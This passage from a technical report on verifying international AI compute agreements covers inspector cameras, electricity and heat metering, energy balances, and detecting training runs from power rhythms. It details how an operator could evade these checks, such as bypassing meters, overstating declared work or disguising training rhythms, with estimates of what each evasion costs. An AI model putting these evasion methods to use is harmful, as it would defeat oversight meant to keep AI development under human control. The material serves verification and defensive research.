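The system takes still pictures instead of video. According to the IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7*, stills save battery power and are easier to process and analyze. The sensitive parts sit in a protected core, so people other than inspectors can replace faulty parts around it without casting doubt on the pictures. This design would suit a data center, where the operator's technicians are on site every day but inspectors are not.

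### How often to take a picture

Under the IAEA's rule, the camera should record at least two images of any item that someone moves, because a single image shows that the item moved but not in which direction. The interval between pictures therefore has to be well below the shortest possible removal time. Intervals range from one second to ten minutes or more. They are short in enrichment plants and long in stores of spent fuel, where moving anything requires a crane and is slow.

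Suppose that the fastest recabling worth worrying about in the example hall takes ten minutes. Two images then require an interval of five minutes, which is 12 pictures an hour from each camera. With 50 cameras, 30 days produce

50 × 12 × 24 × 30 = 432,000 images.

This leaves no margin, since a technician who finished in nine minutes might appear in only one image. Ten minutes is also generous. It may be about right for a bundle of cables, but moving a single cable from one port to another takes less than a minute. Shorter acts quickly become expensive to cover:

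| Shortest act to catch | Interval | Images from 50 cameras in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 432,000 |
| 2 minutes | 1 minute | 2.2 million |
| 30 seconds | 15 seconds | 8.6 million |
| 2 seconds | 1 second | 130 million |

A fixed interval also lets people who know the schedule time their work to fall between pictures. Varying the interval at random would prevent this. If the average interval were five minutes, an act lasting one minute would have roughly a 20% chance of appearing in a picture. The camera would probably miss a single act of that length, but it would probably catch at least one if a plan needed twenty of them.

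Cameras would produce far fewer images if they took pictures quickly only when something was happening. The IAEA's system can do this because opening an electronic seal can trigger the camera. If each of the hall's 110 monthly repairs took half an hour and two cameras filmed it at one picture a second, the repairs would add about 400,000 images a month, which would nearly double the total but leave it far below 130 million. Racks without doors need a different trigger. The IAEA has a laser curtain that detects anything entering a marked-off storage area, and by the end of 2024 it had installed the curtain at five facilities in four states as an alternative to sealing each cask. A similar curtain across the end of a row could trigger the cameras whenever someone walked in.

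### What fifty cameras would cover

If the 313 racks stand in 16 rows of about 20, there are 17 aisles, counting the two along the outer walls. Each row is about 12 meters long. Putting a camera at each end of every aisle takes 34 cameras, and the other 16 can cover the doors, the loading dock, the store of spare parts and the rooms with the power meters.

A camera at each end of an aisle provides redundancy. The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) recommends at least two cameras at the points where uranium cylinders enter and leave the process in an enrichment plant, in case one fails, has its view blocked or is knocked out of position. Blocked views would be common in a server hall, where an open cabinet door or a lifting trolley can hide half an aisle. The two cameras also film each other, which makes it harder to approach one unseen and hold a photograph of an empty aisle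 in front of its lens. In 2011 the IAEA was developing a laser range finder to detect that trick by measuring the distance to whatever is in front of the camera.

Cameras are good at detecting machines that arrive or leave. A server with eight accelerators typically weighs over 100 kilograms, so moving one usually takes two people or a lift, much as moving a fuel cask takes a crane. Bringing in 790 undeclared accelerators would take 99 such servers. Even if the cameras and the people reviewing the pictures missed nine arrivals out of ten, the chance of missing all 99 would be about 1 in 30,000 if the misses were independent. As with copied seals, they may not be. A single accelerator is also much easier to move, since it weighs a few kilograms and fits in a backpack.

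Cabling is much harder to check. A 5-megapixel picture is about 2,600 pixels wide. With a lens that covers 90 degrees, one pixel at the far end of a 12-meter aisle represents about 7 millimeters, while an optical cable is 2 or 3 millimeters thick. At 3 meters the cable would be a pixel or so wide, but hundreds of others would hang around it. A fish-eye lens, which the IAEA uses to cover more than 180 degrees, spreads the same pixels over twice the angle. The pictures would therefore show someone working behind a particular cabinet for six minutes, but not which cable went into which port. Inspectors would have to compare that cabinet with the baseline record at their next visit. Cables under the floor or in trays above the racks are out of view, which is one reason to seal the ducts.

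Cameras also need light. The IAEA warns that a loss of lighting will ultimately make surveillance inconclusive, and it has developed a battery-powered LED lamp as a backup. Some operators keep their halls dark when nobody is working, so either the agreement would have to require permanent lighting, or the inspectorate would have to install its own lamps and investigate any darkness as a fault.

The cameras would reveal almost nothing about computation. A rack training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions, and an operator can stop the run before an inspection and restart it afterwards without anyone entering the hall. Like seals, cameras can only support the baseline record and show whether anyone went near the meters and network taps.

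### Finding the pictures that matter

An inspector looking at ten pictures a second without a break would need 12 hours to review 432,000 pictures. Real review is slower. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* (Thomas, Passerini and colleagues, 2021) reports that at some nuclear facilities an inspector needs several working days on average to review one month of surveillance. If each hall took two days a month, 100 halls would need 2,400 days of review a year, or roughly a dozen full-time reviewers.

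For years the IAEA's software has marked pictures in which the scene changed. This works well in a storage area where nothing moves for weeks, but less well in busy areas, where every passing technician changes the scene. The agency has therefore been training image-recognition models to look for particular objects.

Thomas, Passerini and colleagues tested one such model on casks of spent fuel. They marked the casks in 2,384 pictures from 23 cameras at five facilities, trained the model on about 1,900 of the pictures and tested it on the other 475. It achieved a mean average precision of 92.9%. This score combines recall (the share of the real casks that the model finds) and precision (the share of its detections that are correct) across all sensitivity settings. The number of misses depends on the setting that the inspectorate chooses, so the score does not mean that the model misses 7.1%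 of casks. A more sensitive setting misses fewer casks but produces more false detections. The test was probably easier than real use, because the researchers picked the test pictures at random from the same collection, so most would have come from cameras that also supplied training pictures.

Later work analyzed whole events instead of single pictures. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) found that deep learning models were far more accurate than motion detection at spotting casks on their way from the cooling pond to dry storage at Canadian-designed reactors. The software flags the events, and inspectors interpret them. By mid-2025, the IAEA had authorized this kind of review at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan.

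The European Commission's Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that a new tool for the EU's own nuclear inspectors cut the events that needed a close look from 700 in six months to 11, a reduction of 98%, while still finding everything that matters. For an inspectorate, the important claim is that the tool still finds everything that matters, because a tool that flagged nothing would also reduce the workload. The page gives no miss rate or number of test events to support that claim.

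Measuring a low miss rate takes a lot of work because real violations are rare. Inspectors would have to stage them, for instance by having a colleague carry a server into the hall without telling the reviewers. To be 95% confident that the software misses fewer than 5% of such events, they would need to stage 59 without a miss, or 299 to show that it misses fewer than 1%.

A model trained on casks would also have to learn to recognize servers, crates, trolleys and open cabinets. *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance Review* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues, 2023) notes that each type of nuclear facility needs its own trained or adjusted model, and that inspectorates cannot send sensitive pictures to outside contractors for labeling. It proposes adjusting an existing model with a few pictures that inspectors label as they review them. Computer-generated pictures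 would avoid the secrecy problem, but models can learn the wrong features from them. *Using Object Detection to Train Better Image Classifiers* (Gastelum, Shead and Marshall, 2023) describes a set of more than a million real and computer-generated pictures of uranium containers. Models trained on the computer-generated ones had this problem and performed worse on real pictures than they should have.

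Newer general-purpose models that handle both text and images may reduce the need for training, since a reviewer could type in what to look for. In *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) tried such tools on pictures from a training exercise. The software processed the pictures overnight, and the people who saw the results liked being able to search by text. These results are encouraging, but they give little indication of how often the search would miss something.

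In a data center, recognizing people and servers is probably easier than telling an illicit change from a repair, since the two can look just alike. The IAEA finds cameras most effective in storage areas, where few activities could be mistaken for a removal. The example hall has repairs every day, along with cleaning, cabling work and deliveries. The software would have to compare each event with the operator's reports, as inspectors do with cabinet openings, and pass on only the events that don't match. A reviewer would then check for an innocent explanation before anyone called an event an alarm. The 14-day limit means reviewing the pictures at least weekly.

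### Cameras on the chips and at the gates

Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras in case routine inspections are too infrequent to catch an operator moving chips. Their plan uses perimeter controls and security cameras pointed at the chips, mainly to stop declared chips from leaving the data center. It would be easier to carry out if countries gathered their AI chips at a few sites. Other companies could still use the chips remotely.

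Scher and Thiergart rate a group of measures that includes video surveillance and tamper-evident seals as highly feasible, meaning they know of no major technological hurdle. They estimate that these measures would take one to five years to design and implement, assuming political will on the scale of the US response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Cameras would probably fall near the short end of that range because they can go into existing halls, while some versions in the group require new chips. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their ratings.

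The cameras should belong to the inspectorate. Data centers already have security cameras, but the operator controls those recordings and could edit them. Several parties can share a camera if the camera itself protects the pictures. The IAEA designed its system so that a state or another inspectorate could use the same cameras without extra security measures, and some national authorities supply cameras for joint use.

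Gate monitoring needs fewer cameras because all hardware would have to pass through one loading dock. Inspectors would seal the other exits large enough for a server, or fit them with alarms if they are fire exits. Arms control inspectors monitored gates under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, with Americans at a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk and Soviets at a plant in Utah. PNNL makes a similar case for cameras at enrichment plants, where they can record every cylinder that passes, declared or not, and give inspectors their own count to compare with the operator's.

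Gate cameras could handle the traffic at the example hall. If each of the 110 monthly repairs replaced a whole server, about 220 crates would go in or out each month, or seven a day. A camera could photograph each crate on a scale, which would give inspectors an independent check on the count of spares and failed parts. But a crate of faster accelerators looks like a crate of ordinary ones, so inspectors would still need to open a sample. People could carry single accelerators out unless guards searched their bags, and someone could send a finished model out over a network cable. Gate cameras would also miss any rearrangement inside the hall, so the inspectorate would still want cameras in the aisles.

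### What the operator stands to reveal

Cameras in the aisles would record the operator's staff, their screens and the insides of its machines. Some of this information is commercially valuable, and a state may worry that foreign inspectors are collecting material for their own country's intelligence service. An operator can therefore have honest reasons to resist cameras, and the agreement should address these concerns before the cameras are installed.

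The simplest remedy is to fix each camera's view. Both sides agree on what it shows, keep a reference picture and lock the settings, because the IAEA's camera can pan and zoom electronically. One camera can record up to four separate views, and Sandia National Laboratories describes a separate encryption certificate for each, so the parties could decide who may open which view. The operator could also receive a copy of everything recorded, and so know exactly what the inspectors have.

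Low resolution gives some protection too. At 7 millimeters per pixel, a picture taken from the far end of an aisle shows that a server is open but very little of its circuit board. It also doesn't let inspectors follow cables, so protecting the operator's secrets partly conflicts with giving inspectors evidence. This conflict is worst during repairs, when inspectors need close pictures of open machines. One compromise is for the technician to pull the server out, replace parts at a screened bench and return the server in view of the camera, with the parts going through the sealed crates.

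Masking blacks out part of the picture, such as a workstation screen or people's faces. The camera would have to apply the mask before it signs the picture, because any later change would make a genuine picture look altered. Every mask creates a blind spot that both sides know about, which is harmless over a screen on a far wall but not over a cabinet. Where possible, it is better to move a screen out of the hall than to mask it.

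The operator can also insist that the pictures stay in the building. The IAEA already reviews some of its recordings on site, but doing so here would mean sending an inspector to each hall every week or so. A review computer in a sealed cabinet could reduce that burden by examining all the pictures on site and releasing only those it cannot match to a declared repair. The operator would then hand over a few pictures a month instead of 432,000. The inspectorate would depend heavily on the software's miss rate, so its inspectors should still look through a random sample of the unreleased pictures at each visit.

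## Metering electricity and accounting for all of it

Cameras reveal almost nothing about computation, but the electricity supply shows how hard the accelerators are working. The example hall draws 14 megawatts, so a forbidden run that occupies all of it for 29 days uses

14 MW × 29 days × 24 hours ≈ 9,700 megawatt-hours, or 9.7 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

That is about what 900 American homes use in a year. Slowing the run down doesn't reduce the total, since 790 accelerators working for a year also use 9.7 GWh. The operator can pause the run for every visit, but the run still needs the same amount of electricity. Whether inspectors would notice depends on how closely they can account for the electricity the hall uses.

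### How a meter works

Power is voltage multiplied by current. In an alternating supply, both swing back and forth 50 or 60 times a second and can be slightly out of step, so a meter has to measure them at the same time. It samples both thousands of times a second, multiplies each pair of samples and averages the results to get the power. It then adds up the power over time to get the energy.

The cables that feed a server hall carry too much current to pass through a meter. A current transformer, which is a ring around the cable, produces a copy of the current that is perhaps a thousand times smaller. A voltage transformer does the same for high voltages. Somebody has to enter both ratios in the meter's settings, and a wrong ratio makes every reading wrong by the same factor.

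A meter's accuracy class is its largest permitted error, in percent, over its normal working range. A class 0.5 meter on the hall's supply can be wrong by 70 kilowatts, about the draw of 50 accelerators. The transformers add their own errors, so if the meter and both transformers are class 0.5 and all err in the same direction, the total error can reach 1.5%, or 210 kilowatts. The permitted errors are usually larger at light load.

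Some current sensors aren't suitable for metering energy. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a coil around the supply to a single accelerator and sampled the current about 200,000 times a second. Such a coil picks up rapid changes, which help to identify the type of work, but it can't add up energy because it doesn't register a steady current or measure voltage. Ordinary current transformers also don't work on direct current, which some newer data centers distribute at 800 volts, so inspectors would need another type of sensor there.

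### Site feed, hall distribution or rack

Inspectors can measure electricity where it enters the site, where it divides inside the hall, or at each rack. The meter counts below assume two grid connections and two power feeds to each rack.

| Position | Meters | What the readings show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site feed | 2 | All electricity from the grid | Power from generators on the site, and which equipment used the electricity |
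| Hall distribution | About 20 | How much goes to each group of racks and to cooling | Which racks in a group are working |
| Rack | 626 | When each rack works, and how hard | What it computes, and anything outside the racks |

A meter at the site feed is the cheapest option, and the utility already has one there for billing. Its readings are useful evidence because the utility wants to be paid for everything it delivers, unless the utility and the operator belong to the same state. Even this one meter would expose an operator that carelessly paused prohibited work for announced visits, because power would fall sharply before each visit and recover afterwards. The operator can avoid the drop by running permitted work on the accelerators while the inspectors are there.

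Rack meters give much more detail. A rack in the hall draws about 40 kilowatts, so an error of 1% is 400 watts, less than the 700 watts that one H100 can draw. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), which describes an experiment on adjusting a data center's demand to suit the grid, used rack meter readings taken every 20 seconds or every minute to check the accelerators' own power readings. That is frequent enough to add up energy use, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found with simulated data, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, that recognizing training by its power pattern takes at least two readings a second.

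Even at a guessed $2,000 each, 626 meters would cost $1.25 million, compared with $300 million for 10,000 accelerators at $30,000 each. Installing and maintaining the meters is a bigger burden than buying them. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL, 2016) planned to use hundreds of meters to track a computing building that started at 7 megawatts, and was still reviewing their placement and accuracy. LBNL's *Data Center Metering and Resource Guide* (2017) lists the need for shutdowns among the obstacles to installing meters, though the second feed to each rack should make most shutdowns unnecessary here.

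The hall distribution is probably the best place to start metering, because about 20 meters there are enough to measure computing and cooling separately. Rack meters become worthwhile if the operator declares that racks do different work or that some are idle.

Reading the power sensors built into the accelerators would be cheaper still, but the operator controls the software that reports those figures. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) also gives their error as about 5%, which is 700 kilowatts for the whole hall.

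### Protecting the meters

Electricity theft is the closest everyday equivalent to cheating these meters, and a data center operator could use the same methods with better engineers. Thieves usually run a cable around the meter or make it read low, and careful ones divert only part of their supply so that the bill still looks plausible.

Inspectors therefore need sealed housings for the current transformers, their terminals and the thin wires to the meter, as well as for the meter itself, because a fault anywhere along that path lowers the reading. The cable between the grid connection and the first sensor also needs a sealed duct, because anything connected there would draw unmetered power. The seals would be the same pair already proposed for meter housings, one fiber-optic and one electronic.

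Large electricity customers often have two billing meters on one circuit, a main meter and a check meter. The UK government's *Private Network Agreement Annex 7* (2017) lets both share one set of current transformers in some cases. Sharing is reasonable when the buyer and seller mainly worry about faults, but an altered transformer would distort both readings by the same amount. An inspectorate should give each meter its own transformers, preferably from different manufacturers. Two class 0.5 meters that work properly can disagree by 1%, so only a larger difference, or one that grows over time, points to a problem.

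In other respects the billing rules are a good model. Elexon's *Code of Practice 2* (2026) covers British circuits rated up to 100 megavolt-amperes, several times what the hall needs. It has sections on sealing, timekeeping, remote reading and the wiring diagram. The inspectorate could adopt much of this and buy equipment that utilities already use.

Inspectors can use a test load to find a meter that was wrong from the start, which seals and duplicates don't reveal. The load could be one of the large electric heaters that engineers use to test generators. When inspectors switch on a 500-kilowatt heater, the reading on every meter between it and the grid should rise by 500 kilowatts. If one rises by only 250, the meter's ratio is wrong or half of the current is bypassing it. The test checks the sensors, wiring and settings together, and shows which meters serve which circuit. Because the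 hall's own power draw fluctuates, inspectors would switch the heater on and off many times and average the changes. If the fluctuations add a random error of about 280 kilowatts to each measured change, averaging 100 repetitions reduces the error to about 28 kilowatts.

A test load does not reveal a cable that bypasses the meters. Utilities have the same problem with electricity theft, so they compare the energy they send into a neighborhood with the total on the customers' meters. If the gap is bigger than the normal losses in the wires, somebody is probably stealing. Inspectors can do the same calculation for a data center.

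### Balancing what goes in and what comes out

Over any period, the energy that enters the hall must equal the energy that it uses, loses or stores:

grid + generators + battery discharge = computing + cooling + losses + other uses + battery charging.

This is one plausible balance for the hall:

| Use | Power | How inspectors would know it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing racks | 12.5 MW | Rack or distribution meters |
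| Pumps, fans and chillers | 1.0 MW | Distribution meters |
| Losses in transformers, cables and backup supplies | 0.4 MW | Estimates, or the difference between two meters |
| Lighting, offices and the rest | 0.1 MW | Estimates |
| **Total** | **14.0 MW** | Site and generator meters |

Data center engineers summarize such a balance with a ratio called power usage effectiveness, the facility's total energy divided by the energy that goes to the computing equipment. For the hall, it is 14.0 ÷ 12.5 = 1.12.

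This kind of accounting often relies on estimates. LBNL suggests estimating the electricity used by lighting and generator heaters and lost in transformers, and taking the backup supply's losses from the manufacturer's curves. An inspectorate should measure the larger losses itself, at several load levels. *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (2026) explains that the conversion stages' efficiency depends on how the AI load varies, so one measurement at a steady load isn't enough.

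Suppose the metered totals are each wrong by 0.5% and the estimated half megawatt by 20%. If all the errors fall in the worst direction, the balance is off by about 240 kilowatts, or 1.7%. To go unnoticed, undeclared machines behind the site meter could draw no more than that. This is enough power for about 170 accelerators, which would need nearly five years to complete the forbidden run. A hidden room with 790 accelerators would leave 1.1 megawatts unaccounted for.

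The electricity balance has to include on-site generators, because otherwise the operator could power the run from its own supply. Diesel would be hard to conceal because generating 9.7 GWh, at roughly 3.7 kilowatt-hours per liter, takes 2.6 million liters, or about 75 road tankers, which the gate cameras would film. A gas turbine on a pipeline needs no deliveries, so inspectors should meter both its output and its fuel. They would also meter the output of any solar panels.

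Ordinary backup batteries hardly affect the total. Batteries that can power the whole hall for five minutes store about 1.2 megawatt-hours, or 1/8,000 of what the run needs. But they can smooth out second-to-second changes in the supply, so inspectors who want to study the power pattern need meters on the computing side of the batteries.

### Heat as an independent check

The balance fails if a cable comes in from outside and bypasses every meter, because neither side of the equation then includes its power. But practically all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, and the operator has to remove it. Water absorbs 4,186 joules per kilogram for each degree it warms. To carry away 14 megawatts with a rise of 10 degrees Celsius, the cooling system must pump

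14,000,000 ÷ (4,186 × 10) ≈ 334 kilograms of water a second.

A heat meter consists of a flow meter and two thermometers, one on the pipe into the hall and one on the pipe out. If the 790 hidden accelerators used the same cooling water, they would warm it by another 0.8 degrees, which is easy to detect.

Heat measurements are less precise than electrical ones. An error of 0.1 degrees in the temperature difference changes the heat reading by 1%, and a 2% error in the flow brings the total to 3%, or 420 kilowatts. That is enough to power 300 accelerators, six times as many as a class 0.5 electricity meter would miss. Heat readings also lag behind power use because the water and the building take time to warm up, and some heat leaves by other routes. In a hall cooled only by air, the fans would have to move about 1,200 cubic meters of air a second, which inspectors could measure much less accurately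 than water in a pipe.

The operator could also give hidden machines a separate cooling system. Scher and Thiergart mention thermal imaging as a way to check that a site is idle, and a thermal camera could also help find an undeclared outlet for a megawatt of heat. Heat monitoring is useful mainly because a cheating operator would have to alter both the cooling and electrical records and make them agree. It cannot distinguish permitted from forbidden work on the same accelerators.

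### Can an energy total rule out a forbidden run?

The argument that it can is simple. If inspectors can explain 95% of the hall's energy by permitted uses, then at most 5% could have gone into training. Training on 5% of the energy would take 29 ÷ 0.05, or about 579 days, which is probably too slow to be useful. Other shares give other times:

| Unexplained share | Power | Accelerators | Length of the forbidden run |
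|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 70 kW | 50 | 16 years |
| 5% | 700 kW | 500 | 579 days |
| 8% | 1.1 MW | 800 | About a year |
| 20% | 2.8 MW | 2,000 | 145 days |
| 50% | 7 MW | 5,000 | 58 days |

An operator with ten such halls could hide 5% in each and finish in 58 days, if the links between the halls were good enough. The allowance therefore has to apply to everything the operator owns.

A more serious problem is explaining what the electricity was used for. Meters can measure the 12.5 megawatts going into the racks to within a percent or two. But to show that permitted work used it, inspectors have to multiply the declared number of operations by the energy each one takes, and both figures initially come from the operator.

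The operator can overstate the declared work. If it claims to have answered enough requests to keep the hall's computers busy but answered 20% fewer, 20% of the energy is available for training. A power meter can't confirm that the declared work took place, so inspectors would have to check it separately, for example by rerunning a sample on computers they trust.

The operator can also overstate how much energy each operation takes. Losses inside a rack leave some room for this. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that rack power supplies lose 4–6% of the power passing through them, and that the voltage regulators beside the chips lose another 8–12%. If all the rack's power went through both, between 12% and 17% would be lost before reaching a chip. If inspectors didn't know where in that range the equipment fell, that alone would leave more than 5% of the rack's power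 unexplained. They can measure these losses on the actual equipment, but the energy use of the chips themselves is harder to establish because it depends on what they are calculating.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) worked out how much hidden work this uncertainty allows. They measured the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100, an accelerator from 2020, and found that it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. Most of the variation came from the number format (how many bits the chip uses for each number). Within a single 16-bit format, the energy per operation still varied from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on which values were multiplied.

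An inspector who sees only the energy has to accept any total that honest work could have produced. If the declared work consists of *D* operations that could each cost anything from *r*(low) to *r*(high), the operator can do it at the low cost and spend the difference on something else:

hidden operations ≤ [(*r*(high) − *r*(low)) × *D* + *U*] ÷ *r*(hidden).

Here *U* is the uncertainty in the energy that the card uses without computing, and *r*(hidden) is the energy used by one hidden operation. More declared work makes hidden work easier to conceal but leaves less time for it on the card. In the worst case, declared work takes up about 42% of the card's capacity, and the limit on hidden work is 1.16 times what the card could do in the declared format at its rated speed. The ratio can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format.

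This is an upper limit, and a real operator may not be able to reach it. To find what is achievable, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of runs that used nearly the same energy, one with hidden work and one without. The hidden work reached 41% of the card's rated capacity without exceeding the inspector's limit, but the declared work could then occupy only about 22% of the card.

The example run uses 40% of the hall's rated speed. If the test result carried over, the operator could hide the whole run without slowing it down. It probably wouldn't carry over fully, because the hidden operations in the test were of the kind that used the least energy, and they produced nothing useful. In a separate experiment, parts of a real language model used about five times as much energy per operation.

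Extra knowledge lowers the limit considerably. Each row of the table adds to the knowledge assumed in the row above. The last column is a rough conversion that treats the hall as 10,000 copies of the tested card, each with the hall's rated speed. Kimpson and colleagues do not extend their limit to a whole facility.

| What inspectors know | Limit on hidden work, as a share of rated capacity | Shortest forbidden run in the hall |
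|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 29 days, no delay |
| What the declared work costs, from rerunning it at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 34 days |
| The hidden work costs at least as much energy as the tested model parts | 0.071 | 163 days |
| The card is never cold | 0.059 | 196 days |

Only the limits in the last two rows would slow an operator down much, and they rest on assumptions about work that inspectors cannot see. The limit in the second row also requires inspectors to know the accelerators' clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no method for this that inspectors could deploy today. Without the clock speed, rerunning the declared work leaves the limit at about 1. If the hidden work has to use a 16-bit format, as large training runs usually do, the first two limits fall to 0.66 and 0.23. A limit of 0.23 still allows the run to finish in 50 days.

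All these figures come from one accelerator model and its built-in energy counter, and they assume a perfect meter and truthful declarations of how much work was done. Newer chips could give better or worse results. The limits also use only total energy, although second-to-second changes in power contain more information.

Energy totals are more useful when the operator declares no work. With *D* at zero, the only uncertainty left in the formula is about idle power, which Kimpson and colleagues put at 41 watts per card. If hidden work uses as much energy as the tested model parts, 41 watts is enough to run about 5% of the card's capacity, and the forbidden run would take about 220 days. The agreement could remove this allowance by requiring the operator to switch off unused racks. A rack meter should then read zero, and inspectors could interpret it without knowing anything about the chips.

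## Telling training from permitted work in the power record

Energy totals don't show how power changes from second to second. In a large training run, the power draw of thousands of accelerators rises and falls together, which doesn't happen when they answer separate requests. A meter that takes several readings a second can therefore help inspectors recognize the kind of work in a hall, even if it reveals little about the amount.

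### Why training has a rhythm

In ordinary, synchronous training, each accelerator processes its own share of a batch of examples. They then exchange results, adjust the model's parameters and start the next batch together. Engineers call each round an iteration. The accelerators draw close to full power while computing and less while waiting for the exchange to finish. In the published measurements that Kimpson and colleagues used, an iteration takes about a second, computing fills 55–80% of it, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) describes a deeper fall, nearly to idle power.

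If the example hall's accelerators each draw 700 watts while computing, they draw 7 megawatts together, and a 30% drop cuts that by 2.1 megawatts about once a second. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) explains that the job keeps the accelerators in lockstep, so the distribution units, the substation and the grid connection all carry the same swing. Power also dips when all the accelerators wait for a checkpoint to finish, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026).

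Inference has two phases: prefill, a short burst of heavy computation in which the accelerator processes the user's prompt, and decode, in which it generates the answer piece by piece. Serving software handles many requests at once and adds or removes some at every step, so the load keeps changing and has no steady frequency. Power use also fluctuates independently from server to server, so most of the variations cancel out. If the power of each of the hall's 1,250 servers varies by 1 kilowatt, the total varies by only about √1,250, or 35, kilowatts when they vary independently, compared with 1,250 kilowatts when they vary in step.

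This makes training easier to recognize in a large hall than on one chip. Kimpson and colleagues found that the rhythm changed the power by only about 0.4% on a single A100, which has no other accelerators to wait for.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

Software can look for a rhythm by calculating a spectrum, which shows how strongly the power varies at each frequency. A steady rhythm appears as a narrow peak. A real training run is less regular, because every iteration waits for the slowest accelerator. An overheated chip or a congested link can slow the whole run by tens of percent, for tens of seconds to hours. This moves the peak, and a spectrum averaged over several minutes blurs it.

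Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a solution from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. Their detector cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second and compares them with the frame's typical level. It then looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each:

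score = (total contrast along the path − total penalty for changing frequency) ÷ 36.

Contrast is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a frequency's power to the median power in its frame. The penalty is one point for each step up or down the list of frequencies, so the path follows a drifting rhythm when the added contrast outweighs the penalty. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best of about 10⁴⁹ possible paths without trying them all, because it keeps only the best route to each frequency as it moves from frame to frame. Even a record of pure noise has a best path, but strong frequencies in noise jump around, so the penalties keep the score low. In one example, simulated inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

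Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated them. One large training run had 90% of the peak computing power, and eight small jobs for training or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) shared the rest. For comparison, they replaced the large run with inference. They tested 200 five-minute records of each kind, with the detector's threshold set so that 1% of the records with inference raised an alarm. The detector found every large run when the drift was small and 96% of them when it was largest. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% of the runs when there was no drift but only 23% when the drift was moderate.

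The minimum of two readings a second is enough only if each reading averages the power over half a second or less. Detection fell to 32% with a one-second average, because the average covers a whole cycle and smooths it out. A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling needs about 3.4 readings a second. Ordinary electricity billing uses far slower readings, but these rates are still undemanding for a meter.

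Ansari noted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power. The simulation now gives one, but only for a simulated hall. The training half of the model has decent support. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes the same effect at full size. When most accelerators in a cluster work on one training job, their power swings add up to large swings for the whole data center. The inference half has weaker support. Kimpson and colleagues built it themselves and made it deliberately noisy, but they haven't compared it with measured inference.

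They also assumed that the swings reach the meter unchanged, but *Dynamic Modeling of Data Center Computing Loads for Power System Studies* (2026) finds that the equipment between the grid and the chips has its own oscillations, which can amplify those of the load. Equipment could also weaken the signal. Detection fell to 45–63% when the simulated supply almost removed swings of around one cycle a second. Testing the assumption properly would take a real cluster with an external meter, which Kimpson and colleagues plan to use but don't yet have. A company with its own cluster could probably do the experiment within weeks.

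Inspectors want to find a forbidden run on 8% of the hall's accelerators while the rest do permitted work, a case the simulation doesn't cover. In the closest test, the detector found the run every time, but the run had 20% of the peak computing power, and the rest of the load was smaller training and fine-tuning jobs rather than inference. Meters on small groups of racks would help, because the run's 790 accelerators would fill 25 racks and dominate the load there. The operator could instead spread them across the hall, but it would then have to hide the same rhythm in many meters' readings.

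### What a disguise costs

A 1% false-alarm rate sounds low, but a day contains 288 five-minute windows, so one meter would raise about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows. They compare each window's score with 5,000 simulated windows of permitted work and calculate *p*, roughly the share that score at least as high. A running total starts at 1 and changes with every window:

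new total = old total × 1/(2√*p*).

A window with a *p* of 0.25 leaves the total unchanged, a higher *p* reduces it, and a window in the top 1% multiplies it by five. The alarm goes off when the total passes 1,000. If the windows are independent, permitted work has at most a 0.1% chance of causing an alarm, however long the inspectors watch. In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, the test raised three alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

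Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings. At 43 of these, the detector still found at least 95% of the five-minute windows that contained training. One disguise hid 24% of the windows but made the training take 2.6 times as long. Only one kind hid more than half, and they tested two versions of it for a full day:

| | Less costly version | More costly version |
|---|---|---|
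| Five-minute windows hidden | 73% | 55% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 44% | 68% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 75% | 100% |
| Runs caught within a day | 87% | 100% |
| Extra computation for the same result | 93% | 267% |

Neither version slows the hardware, but the model learns less from each operation. If the penalties were the same in the example hall, the forbidden run would take 56 days with the more efficient disguise and 106 days with the other, instead of 29. Both penalties were measured on a model with 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the models an agreement would cover. Tuning the training for the more efficient disguise reduced its penalty to 81%, and nobody knows what it would be for a full-size model.

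Most of the runs that escaped detection for a day would probably have escaped for longer, because in nearly all of them the evidence did not grow on average. An 87% chance of being caught is still high enough to deter an operator, even one whose loss if caught would be several times smaller than its gain if not. But the study tested disguises one at a time, and an operator can choose among them, combine them or invent new ones.

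### Experiments on real chips

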